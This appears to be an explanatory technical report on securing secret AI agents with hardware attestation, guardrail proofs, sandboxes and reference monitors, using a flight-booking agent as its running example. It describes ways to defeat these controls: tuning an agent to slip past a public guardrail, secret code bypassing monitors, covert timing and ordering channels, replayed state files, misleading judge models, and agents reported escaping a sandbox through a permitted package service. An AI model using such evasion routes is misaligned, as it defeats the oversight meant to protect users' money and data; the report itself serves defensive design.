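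Even a careful platform can be late to require a security update. AMD released the later update for these servers in December 2025, four months before it described the flaw. Anyone who knew of the flaw during those months could have used it against a server that the platform considered up to date. Checking version numbers also doesn't protect against an attack that the manufacturer does not intend to fix.

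If a signing key is stolen, the manufacturer must revoke the key's certificate so that verifiers reject any report that depends on it. But someone has to notice the theft first. A developer that extracted the key from its own server would be unlikely to report it, and the reports it signed afterwards would look normal.

The platform can avoid much of this by admitting only agents that run at a cloud company independent of their developer. In October 2025, Flashbots, which runs services for the Ethereum blockchain, learned of a side-channel attack on Intel TDX that required full control of the host. *T-time attack analysis*, its report on the attack, concluded that its products were not directly affected because it used cloud companies that it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor. This approach is workable, but it requires trusting the cloud company's conduct as well as Intel's chip.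 Eisoldt and colleagues add that laws such as the American CLOUD Act can compel cloud companies to disclose customers' data, which for the flight agent could include passport numbers.

To enforce such a rule, the platform needs evidence of where the agent runs. Intel suggests that machine owners identify the certificates of their processors, so that others can judge how well the machines are physically protected. A cloud company could publish a list of its processors, as Meta has started to do for WhatsApp, and AMD's company-specific keys serve a similar purpose. This evidence identifies a chip or a company, but it does not show that the chip is still in the guarded building. Anyone who steals the chip's key can also sign as that chip from anywhere.

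Requiring attestation from two manufacturers would reduce the dependence on any one of them. For example, the developer could run the wrapper on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and the payment service could pay only if both approve. A leaked Intel key would then not be enough to get past L2. But the two machines have to be separate. An NVIDIA graphics processor in an Intel or AMD server has its own attestation, but SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers broke that as well, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Two machines in the same server room also share an owner, who has physical access to both. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which is a further difficulty for treaties because, as Gloria Z points out, manufacturers based in one country may all be subject to the same government.

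Open chip designs could make the hardware itself less secret. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects developing open security chips, and reports that some open designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Researchers can examine an open design for errors and backdoors, but they cannot easily tell whether the factory followed the design or who kept a copy of the chip's key. Publishing the design also does not keep the server's owner away from the machine. Open designs are the furthest from practical use of the measures discussed here, because the flight agent needs a server that its developer can rent or buy today.

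### The flight agent on two servers

The developer could run the wrapper on an AMD server in its own office or rent a protected machine from an independent cloud company. The table shows who could defeat the proof in each case.

| Possible attacker | Developer's own server | Independent cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through the host's software | Possible if the firmware has an unfixed flaw | Only with the cloud company's help or by breaking into its systems |
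| Developer, with physical access | Possible, and AMD does not promise protection | Only by getting into the data centre or obtaining a stolen key |
| Hacker in the developer's network | Needs an unfixed flaw once in control of the host | Reaches the rented machines but not the host |
| Employee of the cloud company | Not involved | Possible |
| Manufacturer | Possible | Possible; with Nitro, the manufacturer is also the cloud company |

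The first case is the server in the office. The platform requires the newest firmware, sends a nonce and receives a valid report with the approved measurement c915. If the developer has extracted the chip's signing key, it can forge this report, insert its own public key and connect the platform to an unrestricted agent. L1 to L4 then all fail. A user could lose 5,000 euros in a day even though the platform has recorded a valid proof that the limit was 500.

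Attestation on this server is still useful. The developer could otherwise change L2 by editing one line, but now needs specialist skills and has to commit a deliberate fraud that would be hard to defend in court. Few travel start-ups would go that far to earn more commission. Attestation also detects honest mistakes, such as an employee starting last month's wrapper. But an agent that handles large payments or many passports offers a larger reward for cheating, so the platform should not rely on the developer's own hardware alone in that case.

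At the independent cloud, the developer has administrator rights only on the machines it rents. It can't carry out attacks that need control of the host or physical access to it unless somebody at the cloud company helps. The platform can confirm that the server is Amazon's by checking the AWS certificate for a Nitro Enclave or the company identifier in an AMD report. On the AMD machine, it must also check that the evidence covers the wrapper and not just the firmware. The cloud company could still cheat, but it has much less reason to than the developer, because it collects the same rent whether or not the agent overspends. Wherever the server is, the proof covers only the copy of the agent that answered, and the developer may be running another copy without attestation.

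For most agents that handle other people's money, the independent cloud is therefore the better choice, even though it adds a company to the trusted computing base. This advantage disappears when the cloud company also develops the agent. If AWS built a flight agent and ran it in a Nitro Enclave, one company would make the hardware, isolate the software, sign the report, guard the building and profit from a breach. The attestation would give users little more assurance than a signed promise. AWS could offer them better evidence by running the agent on a competitor's cloud.

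## Running a secret agent inside published code

Suppose the flight agent runs at an independent cloud company and the platform has received a valid report. The report identifies the wrapper but not the agent, which nobody at the platform has read. Whether L1 to L4 hold therefore depends on how well the wrapper controls an agent that may be trying to get around it.

### From a measured wrapper to an attested response

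Jin and colleagues write the construction as r = f(x, s), where f is the published wrapper, x is the user's request, s is the secret agent and r is the response. The wrapper includes a guardrail, which is a rule or classifier that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. One response then goes through five steps:

1. The developer starts f in a TEE. The hardware records the measurement m, which covers the guardrail and its settings.
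2. The developer passes s to f as data, which leaves m unchanged.
3. A user sends x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the TEE for a signed document that contains m and d.
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the value for the published code, and hashes x and r to see whether the result matches d.

Suppose the developer wants to pretend that an unchecked response went through the guardrail. If it removes the guardrail from f, the measurement changes. If it runs f correctly and edits the response afterwards, the hash no longer matches d. It cannot forge a document because it lacks the signing key. Its remaining option is to run the unmodified wrapper and make it request a document for an unchecked response.

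Somebody has to read f and confirm that it requests an attestation document only for responses that have passed the guardrail, and that nothing else inside the TEE can request one. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent skip the guardrail or overwrite its settings, the document for an unchecked response will still have the right measurement, the right hash and a valid signature.

The agent stays secret because m depends only on f, and d depends only on x and r. The user already has the request and the response, so the document reveals nothing more about the prompt or the code.

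The wrapper can also hash the response alone, as Jin and colleagues do in one version of their system. The user can then confirm that the wrapper produced the response, but not that the response answers the user's question. For example, a developer could take the reply "Yes, this is the cheapest flight" from a conversation about Lisbon and reuse it in one about Madrid. The document includes its signing time, which limits such reuse but does not prevent it. For the flight agent, the hash should cover the request as well.

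### Proof-of-guardrail on a working agent

Jin and colleagues call this kind of evidence proof-of-guardrail and tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans tasks, uses tools and answers messages on chat services. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave as a Telegram bot, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. Their wrapper is the complete enclave image, which contains a small Linux kernel, the necessary libraries and a start-up script. The script isolates the enclave from the network, starts proxies for the permitted connections, sets up the guardrail and launches the agent.

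The agent can reach a language model only through a local server inside the enclave. This server is part of the wrapper. It intercepts inputs, tool calls and outputs, and applies the guardrail to them. A second local server obtains the signed documents. When a user requests a document in the chat, the wrapper itself attaches it to the reply, so the language model cannot make one up.

The document contains more than one measurement. On their project page, Jin and colleagues tell users to compare the one that covers the application code. A platform should also compare the one that covers the whole image, including the kernel, because a modified kernel could interfere with the guardrail.

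They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is an eight-billion-parameter language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact-checking tool that extracts the claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, as GPT-5.1 did, so the proof covers the wrapper's call to Llama Guard but not the model that answered.

To test the proof, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. This is good evidence that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly. However, they did not test an agent that tries to get around the wrapper, which is the attack a platform has most reason to worry about.

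Running everything in the enclave made it slower, mainly because of the extra encryption and the network proxies:

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, same set of questions | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, same set of questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
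| Creating the signed document | 98 ms | | |
| Checking it on the user's side | 5 ms | | |

The times varied a lot between responses, so the percentages are rough. With Llama Guard, a user waits about 3.4 seconds for a checked response instead of 2.5. With Loki, the wait is about 23 seconds instead of 18, and most of it comes from the fact check rather than the enclave. For a developer who wants a fast agent, the choice of guardrail therefore matters more than the attestation.

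The enclave server cost 0.192 dollars an hour, 18.5 times as much as the comparison server at 0.0104 dollars. The factor is this large partly because the comparison server was a t3.micro, a very small machine that is sufficient for OpenClaw without a TEE. The enclave needed a larger machine, an m5.xlarge, because the kernel, the libraries and everything else in the image have to fit in memory. Over a 30-day month, the enclave server costs about 138 dollars and the comparison server about 7.50. A travel company that takes payments would hardly notice the difference, and a developer who already rents a larger server would pay less extra, but it could be enough to deter someone who runs a free bot as a hobby.

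### What a guardrail lets through

A valid proof that a guardrail ran is weak evidence of safety if the guardrail misses much of what it should block. Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard recognised 54% of the unsafe items in their test set. The other 46% would pass, and each could come with a genuine signed document.

Its precision was 0.59, so 59% of the items it flagged as unsafe were unsafe. While catching 54 unsafe items, it would also flag about 38 harmless ones (54 / 0.59 ≈ 92 flagged). Loki did better at finding errors, recognising 81% of the false answers, but it also rejected 39% of the true ones.

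These figures come from ordinary test data, and the results can be worse when the developer is dishonest. Users can check which guardrail ran only if its code is public, which means the developer can read it too. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could study the guardrail's weaknesses and adjust the secret agent until harmful responses pass. The developer could do this on its own computers before the agent has any users, and the later proofs would still be valid. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting correct proofs. They therefore write that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

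They recommend that users demand proofs for guardrails that researchers regard as best practice, since most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code. This would exclude guardrails that a developer deliberately made useless. A developer could still tune an agent to get past a good guardrail, and would gain more from studying one that is widely used. A limit like L2 depends much less on such judgements, because a wrapper can add up payments exactly.

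The wrapper can also add to the secret prompt. The project page describes a fictional investment agent with a private instruction to praise its owner's shares. The published wrapper puts a public instruction before the private prompt, to give balanced information and recommend consulting a financial adviser. The flight agent's wrapper could similarly add an instruction to ignore commission. The proof would show that the model received this instruction but not that the model followed it, because the private prompt might contradict it.

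### Secret text and secret code

The risk from the agent depends on what kind of secret the developer loads. If it is only a prompt, the wrapper treats it as text and passes it to the language model. The prompt can influence what the model writes, but it cannot open a network connection or change a number in memory. Every payment and message still goes through code that the reviewer has read. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the secret to prompts and similar material that cannot run.

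This restriction works only if the wrapper has no other way of turning text into actions. Many agents have a tool that runs commands on their own machine. If the flight agent had such a tool inside the enclave, the secret prompt could make the model use it, and the text would in effect become a program. The wrapper has to leave this tool out or run it somewhere isolated from the guardrail. Weights are also data, provided the wrapper loads them from a file format that cannot contain code.

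With secret code, the danger is more direct. Suppose the developer has written a program that ranks flights by price, stopovers and past delays, and wants to keep it from competitors. If the wrapper simply starts this program next to its own code, the program may be able to:

- reset the running total for L2
- open its own connection to an advertiser
- ask the local attestation server to sign a response that the guardrail never saw

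The signed document would look the same in each case, because the hardware measured the wrapper before the program arrived.

The developer could avoid the problem by publishing the ranking program as part of the wrapper, or by describing the ranking in the prompt and accepting less reliable results. Otherwise the wrapper needs to run the secret program in a sandbox inside the TEE. The TEE protects the wrapper from the host, and the sandbox protects the wrapper and the user's data from the secret program.

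### Confining or checking machine code

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is an early design of this kind. It was designed to let people use a genetic testing or tax service without revealing their data to its operator. Each secret program runs in a sandbox based on Google's Native Client, and the sandbox runs in an enclave protected by Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that isolates a single program. The hardware attests the sandbox, which inspects the program's machine code before starting it and rejects any code that could reach outside the program's own memory or create new code while running.

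The program may use files and the network during setup, for example to load a database. Once it receives the user's data, it loses access to the disk and the network. It can then use only files that the sandbox keeps in protected memory, either loaded beforehand or created temporarily. After the program processes one request and returns its output, the sandbox resets the program's memory to its state before the request. The program therefore cannot collect passport numbers from many users and send them off later.

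Hunt and colleagues compared four protected applications with unprotected versions. Image recognition took 27% longer, email filtering 48%, translation 91% and health analysis 419%. The health application did very little computing per request, so fixed overhead took up most of its running time. The researchers used a laptop with one of the first SGX processors and emulated features that no available chip had, so these figures are estimates for hardware with those features.

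The whole flight agent could not run in such a sandbox, because it has to contact airlines after seeing the user's request and remember what the user has spent that day. The ranking program could run there, since it only needs to receive a list of flights and return it in a different order, while the published wrapper contacts the airline, keeps the running total and makes the payment. Ryoan identifies a program by the key that signed it, so the developer could replace the ranking program with a newer version without needing anyone's approval.

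The sandbox needs a lot of trusted code. In *Confidential Attestation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the amount by moving most of the work to the developer. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with evidence that it obeys certain rules. The recipient only has to check that evidence, which should be quick and simple even though producing it can be slow and complicated.

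The developer compiles the secret program with a compiler that inserts a small test before every risky instruction. Before a memory write, for example, the test checks whether the destination address is within the upper and lower bounds of the permitted area, and stops the program if it isn't. Other tests prevent the program from changing its own code or tampering with the wrapper's data.

A published checker in the enclave then reads the compiled program. It finds every risky instruction and confirms that the right test comes before it, which doesn't require working out what the program does. The program could still evade a test by jumping straight to the instruction after it, so the compiler supplies a list of all permitted jump destinations and the checker confirms that none of them skips a test. The checker rejects the program if a dishonest developer removes a test, so nobody has to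 trust the compiler.

The trusted part has fewer than 2,000 lines of code plus some libraries, and totals 1.9 megabytes. Liu and colleagues put the core library of Ryoan's sandbox at about 19 megabytes. With all protections on, programs ran about 20% slower on average, although one of ten standard benchmark programs slowed by almost 40%. A web server's response time rose by 14.1%.

The small checker is attractive to a platform because a person can read its 2,000 lines. But its rules concern memory, jumps and the channels out of the enclave, and Liu and colleagues state that their system does not check whether the program computes the right result. A ranking program that puts the airlines with the highest commission first would pass every test, so L5 would be no better protected than before. The prototype also serves only one user at a time, and in a program with several threads (parts that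 run at the same time), one thread could change an address after another has tested it.

### A manifest that fixes the permitted channels

The newest of these designs is the two-way confidential virtual machine (2cVM), which Thijsman and colleagues built in 2026 for several organisations that want to compute something together without showing each other their data or code. Its outer layer is an AMD confidential virtual machine. Its inner layer uses WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs first created for web browsers, instead of ordinary machine code.

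A WebAssembly program can directly access only its own memory. It cannot read a file, open a connection or even read the clock unless the surrounding system gives it a function to do so. The program must declare which functions it needs, so a reviewer can see what it will be able to do before it starts. If a ranking program declares no network function, the reviewer knows that it cannot open a connection, whatever its code does.

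The participants write down who may do what in a document called the Commitment Manifest. It lists the participants, the programs and their permitted functions, the connections between the programs, the data each program may read, and who receives each output. The system then works as follows:

1. A participant sends the agreed manifest to a control program in the virtual machine, which locks it. The control program refuses any later manifest until someone resets the machine.
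2. The other participants request a report, which covers their nonce and the control program's public key. The control program signs the manifest with the matching private key, so the report vouches for the key, and the key vouches for the manifest.
3. Participants who are satisfied send in their programs and data. The control program compares the functions that each program declares with the manifest and discards the program if they do not match.
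4. The control program connects the admitted programs as the manifest prescribes, runs them and gives each participant only the outputs intended for that participant.

For the flight agent, a manifest could look like this:

| Program | Supplied by | May access | May not access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (secret) | Developer | List of flights, user's wishes | Network, passport number |
| Filter (secret) | Platform | Ranked list | Network, passport number |
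| Booking (published) | Developer | Filtered list, passport number, airline, payment service | Any other address |

The secret ranking program never receives the passport number, so it cannot leak it to an advertiser. Reviewers only have to read the booking program and the system around it.

The second row partly addresses the problem of developers tuning an agent against a public guardrail. Because the programs are hidden from one another, the platform can supply a filter that the developer has never seen. Thijsman and colleagues propose such filters as future work, mainly to keep private data out of the output. But users cannot read the filter either, so they have to trust the platform's judgement. The developer could also learn something about the filter by watching which flights it removes.

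The manifest, as described, restricts what a program may access but does not identify its exact code, so the developer could supply a different ranking program under the same manifest after a restart. This suits a developer who improves the program every week, but an auditor's opinion about one version does not apply to the next.

The slowdown depends on how a program uses memory. A matrix calculation ran 6.18% slower than in an ordinary virtual machine, mostly because of WebAssembly rather than AMD's memory encryption. Looking up random entries in a database took about twice as long. A small image classifier took 14% longer, but the ordinary version ran almost twice as fast when compiled with optimisations that WebAssembly does not allow. The ranking program is a realistic candidate for this sandbox, but the model itself is not yet, because none of these tests involved a large language model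 or a graphics processor.

The software is also a prototype that nobody has formally audited. It does not verify participants' identities or encrypt its connections, and a real service would need to do both. It runs one job over data that participants submitted in advance, whereas the flight agent has to hold a conversation. Microsoft sells a related service, Azure Confidential Clean Rooms. According to Thijsman and colleagues, its participants can change the rules by vote, and the programs inside appear to be able to see each other's data. Their own design, which has a patent application pending, competes with Microsoft's service.

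The costs of the four approaches come from different machines and workloads, so they only give an idea of the order of magnitude:

| Approach | What the published code does with the secret | Measured slowdown | Main obstacle for the flight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (Jin and colleagues) | Passes it to the model as text | 25 to 38% | The developer has to publish all its code |
| Ryoan | Confines the program and resets it after each request | 27 to 419% | No network access once user data has arrived |
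| Confidential Attestation | Checks inserted tests before running the program | About 20% on average | Needs a special compiler; one user at a time |
| 2cVM | Gives the program only the functions in the manifest | 6% to about double | Runs prepared jobs, not conversations |

A developer who only needs to keep the prompt secret should choose the first approach, because the other three add a sandbox that may contain errors. If some code has to stay secret, the best plan is to keep that part small, give it no network access and have published code handle payments.

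Even a short list of permitted channels can allow too much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test in July 2026 in which agents escaped from a sandbox by making a permitted software package service send internet requests for them. A correct attestation would have certified that sandbox.

### What still leaks from the enclosure

Under L3, passport data may go only to the airline. The OpenClaw system as built would not enforce this, because Jin and colleagues do not try to hide the conversation from the developer. The developer usually operates the chat account through which users reach the agent, and can read every message there. To protect a passport number, the user's device has to encrypt it so that only the wrapper can decrypt it.

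Even then, a secret program that has received the passport number can pass it on through channels that the rules permit. Thijsman and colleagues point out that their system controls which channels exist but not what a program sends through them. Suppose the ranking program did receive the number and had eight similar flights to choose from. Its developer could have written it so that each choice stands for a number from 0 to 7. Learning which flight came first would then give the developer three bits, since 2^3 = 8. The recommendation would look normal to the user and to the filter.

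Timing can leak data in the same way. Hunt and colleagues calculate that a program that can finish after any one of eight intervals leaks three bits per request. A nine-digit passport number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits, so ten bookings could be enough to leak it. Resetting the program after each request makes this harder, because the program cannot remember which digits it has sent. But if it can generate random numbers, it can pick a random part of the passport number to send each time, and the developer will eventually have all of it. The program could also use the travel dates, which differ from booking to booking, to choose which part to send.

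The length of a message can also carry information. On AWS, the enclave communicates through a parent instance that the developer controls, so the developer can see when encrypted messages pass and how long they are, even if it cannot read them.

The designs contain several countermeasures:

- **Fixed size.** Ryoan pads or cuts every output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. Confidential Attestation pads its messages to a fixed length.
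- **Fixed time.** Hunt and colleagues suggest making every request take equally long, but did not build this. It would be cheap for a ranking program with predictable running times and expensive for an agent that sometimes needs two seconds and sometimes a minute.
- **A cap on the output.** Liu and colleagues let the owner of the data limit a result to a certain number of bits. A hospital could allow a drug company's secret program to return a single bit, showing whether any suitable patients exist.

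A one-bit cap is a strong guarantee, but it is useless for an agent that has to recommend a flight in a sentence or two. Padding and fixed response times are more practical, but they don't stop the agent from hiding information in the recommendation itself. WebAssembly cannot guarantee that a calculation takes the same time for all inputs, and Thijsman and colleagues leave leaks through deliberate delays to future work. The only complete protection is to keep the passport number away from the secret program, as in the manifest above.

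The host can also learn secrets through side channels. Hunt and colleagues cite an attack on SGX in which the operating system reconstructed words and images from the order in which a program accessed its memory. Confidential Attestation counts how often the operating system interrupts the program and stops the program if the interruptions are suspiciously frequent. This does not prevent attacks that work without interruptions, such as some that use the processor's shared cache. A secret program can also deliberately leak data through these side channels if its developer controls the host, which is another reason to run the agent at an independent cloud company.

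The developer's secrets can also leak to users and competitors. Responses depend on the secret agent, so anyone who asks enough questions can learn something about it. A competitor could submit hundreds of flight lists and work out roughly how the ranking program weighs price against stopovers. Ryoan does not try to stop a developer's program from revealing its own secrets through its output, and attestation has no effect on such leaks.

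The published parts also reveal some information about the agent. Anyone who reads the OpenClaw wrapper can see which outside services it may call, and a manifest shows every participant how many programs the agent consists of and what each one may access. A competitor of the flight agent's developer would learn the names of the agent's suppliers and that it has a separate ranking program. A developer who considers even that a trade secret cannot use this construction, because the platform needs this information to check L1.

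## Which limits a monitor can enforce

A sandbox determines which channels an agent has. The flight agent needs at least two, one to the airline and one to the payment service. L2 to L4 concern what it sends through them, so the wrapper has to check each payment and message before letting it out. A wrapper can enforce some limits perfectly this way, but it cannot enforce others at all, however good its code is.

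### Three requirements for a monitor

A component that decides about every action of a program by a fixed policy is called a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. These people could write their own programs, so the Air Force had to expect that one of them would try to take over the machine. The monitor checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements:

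- **Nobody can tamper with it.** If someone can alter the monitor, nobody can certify the system.
- **It is always invoked.** Most machines of the time checked users' programs but suspended the checks for the operating system. An attacker could therefore get the operating system to do what his own program could not.
- **It is small enough to analyse and test.** Operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate that much code.

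In the flight agent, the monitor is the part of the wrapper that allows or blocks payments and messages. The TEE and the sandbox protect it from tampering. The developer can keep it small by separating it from the code that calls the language model.

The second requirement is easy to get wrong. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a monitor they built that inserts checks where an agent's software calls tools or sends web requests. They state that FORGE does not cover actions that bypass these points, such as writing directly to a network connection. Secret code in the flight agent could do this, so the wrapper should check traffic at the enclave's only network exit, which the agent cannot bypass.

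Even there, the rule has to cover every way of sending data. For example, looking up a website's address sends the website's name to a server. If the wrapper allows such lookups without checking them, the agent can leak a passport number by putting it in the name.

### Why stopping a run enforces only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with a different input.

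Schneider treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps, s. A test p(s) is true if the run is acceptable. The monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. **Each run counts on its own.** A program complies if p(s) is true for every run s that it can produce. The monitor observes one run, so it cannot apply a rule that compares several.
2. **A bad beginning stays bad.** If p(t) is false for a beginning t, then p is false for every continuation of t. The program might stop right after t, so the monitor cannot let t pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
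3. **A violation shows after finitely many steps.** If p(s) is false, there is a number i such that p is already false for the first i steps of s. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to intervene.

Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. L2 is a safety property because the monitor can refuse the payment that would take the day's total above 500 euros.

Now suppose the platform sets a limit that the user must eventually receive every ticket the agent has paid for. As long as the run continues, the ticket may still arrive, so no step definitely breaks the limit. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who takes a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller can still stop and do nothing.

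A deadline of ten minutes would turn this into a safety property, because the violation would happen at a definite moment. But the monitor still could not enforce it, since stopping the agent would not make it meet the deadline. The monitor could only record the breach, which might help the user claim a refund.

L5 fails the first condition. Suppose the agent recommends a flight for 240 euros when another costs 190. Finding out whether commission was the reason requires knowing what the agent would have recommended in a different run, with the same request but no airline paying commission. The same problem arises when a program hides a passport number in the order of the flights, because each order looks normal on its own.

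A monitor can leak information by refusing messages. Suppose the wrapper refuses every message that contains the user's passport number. A program that does not have the number could then learn it by sending guesses until one is refused. *guardscope* (2026) mentions a published attack on agents that extracts information from refusals.

Schneider notes that a monitor can still prevent a secret from having influence by enforcing a stricter rule, as long as that rule is a safety property. For L3, the rule could be "A program that has read the passport number may contact only the airline." This would also block harmless messages to anyone else, making the agent less useful.

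### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold an action back and release it later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold the payment waits until the agent issues the confirmation and then releases both. If the monitor has to decide immediately whether to allow an irreversible payment, it can't enforce this rule.

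The wrapper can therefore hold a payment while it waits for the user's approval under L4, but not until the ticket arrives if the airline issues tickets only after receiving the money. Ray also considers monitors that replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. This does not make more rules enforceable, but it can make the agent more useful, for example if the monitor books the cheaper of two flights instead of refusing.

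### The spending cap as a state machine

Schneider describes monitors as state machines. The machine starts in a given state, and each step of the program either moves it to a new state or has no permitted move, in which case the monitor rejects the step. For L2, the state consists of a date and a total for each user. When the agent requests a payment, the monitor does the following:

1. If a new day has started, store the new date and set the total to 0.
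2. If the total plus the payment is at most 500, add the payment to the total and then send it.
3. Otherwise, refuse the payment and leave the total unchanged.

Here is the machine's response to five payments for one user:

| Time | Payment (euros) | Total before | Total plus payment | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | 180 | 0 | 180 | Allow | 180 |
| Monday 9:05 | 240 | 180 | 420 | Allow | 420 |
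| Monday 14:00 | 120 | 420 | 540 | Refuse | 420 |
| Monday 14:10 | 80 | 420 | 500 | Allow | 500 |
| Tuesday 8:00 | 150 | 0 | 150 | Allow | 150 |

Schneider's basic monitor would shut the agent down at the third payment. He notes that a monitor can instead inform the program and let it continue, without changing which rules are enforceable. Letting the agent continue is more practical here because it can then look for a cheaper flight.

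The payment of 240 euros also needs approval under L4, and a second state machine can check that. If every payment must pass both machines, both limits hold, so a reviewer can examine each machine separately.

The reviewer should look at four details of the spending cap:

- **The clock.** Ray uses almost the same rule as an example and requires a trusted clock. If the host supplies the time, it can start a new day whenever it likes.
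- **Simultaneous payments.** Suppose the total is 420 and two payments of 80 euros arrive together. If the wrapper checks both before adding either, it allows both, and the total rises to 580. It has to check and add in one indivisible step.
- **Refunds.** If refunds reduce the total, someone who can fake a refund can reset the cap. It is safer to let the total only rise during the day.
- **Midnight.** The agent can spend 500 euros at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later without violating L2.

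Totals that only rise also make rules easier to check. Ray proves that a program can determine whether rules that compare such totals with fixed numbers could ever block anything. No program can do this for every rule that uses two counters that can both rise and fall, and tests whether they are zero. A platform that wants to check many developers' rules automatically should therefore accept only rules that compare rising totals with fixed numbers.

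### Four copies of the agent, or one old state

Online services usually run several copies of the same software to serve many users at once. In Schneider's construction, each new copy of a program starts with a new monitor in its initial state. If the flight agent runs in four copies, each therefore starts with a total of 0 for the same user:

| Request | Copy's own total | Decision by the copy | Shared total | Decision with a shared total |
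|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A: 500 euros | 0 | Allow | 0 | Allow |
| Copy B: 500 euros | 0 | Allow | 500 | Refuse |
| Copy C: 500 euros | 0 | Allow | 500 | Refuse |
| Copy D: 500 euros | 0 | Allow | 500 | Refuse |
| **Money spent** | | **2,000** | | **500** |

All four copies run the approved wrapper and can present valid reports with the measurement c915. Each copy stays within its limit of 500 euros, but the user loses 2,000 euros in total.

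The developer can also exceed the daily limit with a single copy. A TEE's memory does not survive a restart, so the wrapper has to save the total to a file on a disk that the developer or the host controls. The wrapper can encrypt and sign the file so that nobody can change it. But the developer can save the morning's file, when the total was 0, and restart the wrapper with it after the agent has spent 500 euros. The wrapper accepts the old file because its signature is genuine. Three such restarts again allow 2,000 euros of spending in one day.

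Forough and colleagues list freshness as a security goal for agents, meaning that nobody can pass off old attestation evidence or old results as current. A saved total needs the same protection. The wrapper cannot provide it alone, because after a restart all of its state comes from the disk.

The solution is to keep the total where the developer cannot copy or reset it. The payment provider is the obvious place. Schneider notes that if all the events relevant to a rule happen at one component, that component can enforce the rule and is the only one users need to trust. The provider has to count per user rather than per copy of the agent, and all payments have to go through it. If the agent can use two providers, each with its own cap of 500 euros, the user can lose 1,000 euros.

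If the provider does not offer such a cap, an independent company could run a small service that keeps a running total of payments. Before each payment, the wrapper sends the amount and a nonce to the service. The service adds the amount if the new total is at most 500, and signs its answer together with the nonce so that the developer cannot reuse an earlier approval. This adds a network request to every payment, and the agent cannot pay when the service is down.

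The developer could avoid most of these requests by giving each of the four copies a fixed budget of 125 euros. The counter service would still have to record which budgets it has handed out, or a restart would produce a new budget. Also, no copy could book a flight for 180 euros, even if the user had spent nothing that day.

### Following data through the agent

To enforce L3, the monitor has to know which messages contain passport data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that attaches labels to messages, tool results and the agent's actions. Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. A typical rule is that a tool call may send data out only if all recipients may read it, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls permitted flow.

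Nobody can determine exactly which parts of its input a language model used for an answer, so FIDES has to give the answer the labels of everything the model has read. For example, if the model reads a passport number labeled "airline only", everything it writes afterwards is also labeled "airline only". The monitor then blocks any message to the payment service, even one that contains only an amount and a booking reference.

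This spread of labels is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates it in groups of agents that work together on a task and pass data to one another. The paper measures the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or took place under one. In groups of five agents with four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points over the best possible network. Spreading the work over more agents reduced label creep, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also reduced label creep.

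None of these arrangements completely prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. Their simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

The flight agent can avoid most of the problem because its model does not need the passport number. The user enters the number in a separate form, and the wrapper gives the model a placeholder such as "passport-1". When the model writes a booking request, the wrapper inserts the real number, but only in a message to the airline. The label never reaches the model, and the monitor has to check only one channel.

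This does not work if the user types a passport number into the chat or uploads a photo of the passport. The wrapper then has to recognise the number before the model sees it. Ray gives "contains personal data" as an example of a condition that, unlike a spending cap, only a fallible judge can check.

Such judges are often language models, and an attacker can mislead them. Ray took 35 descriptions of harmful actions and added a short statement to each that an administrator had already approved the action. The share of harmful actions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 models tested this way.

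### What policy systems have achieved

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Some runs include a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool result to make the agent do something else, such as send the attacker money. The tests measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

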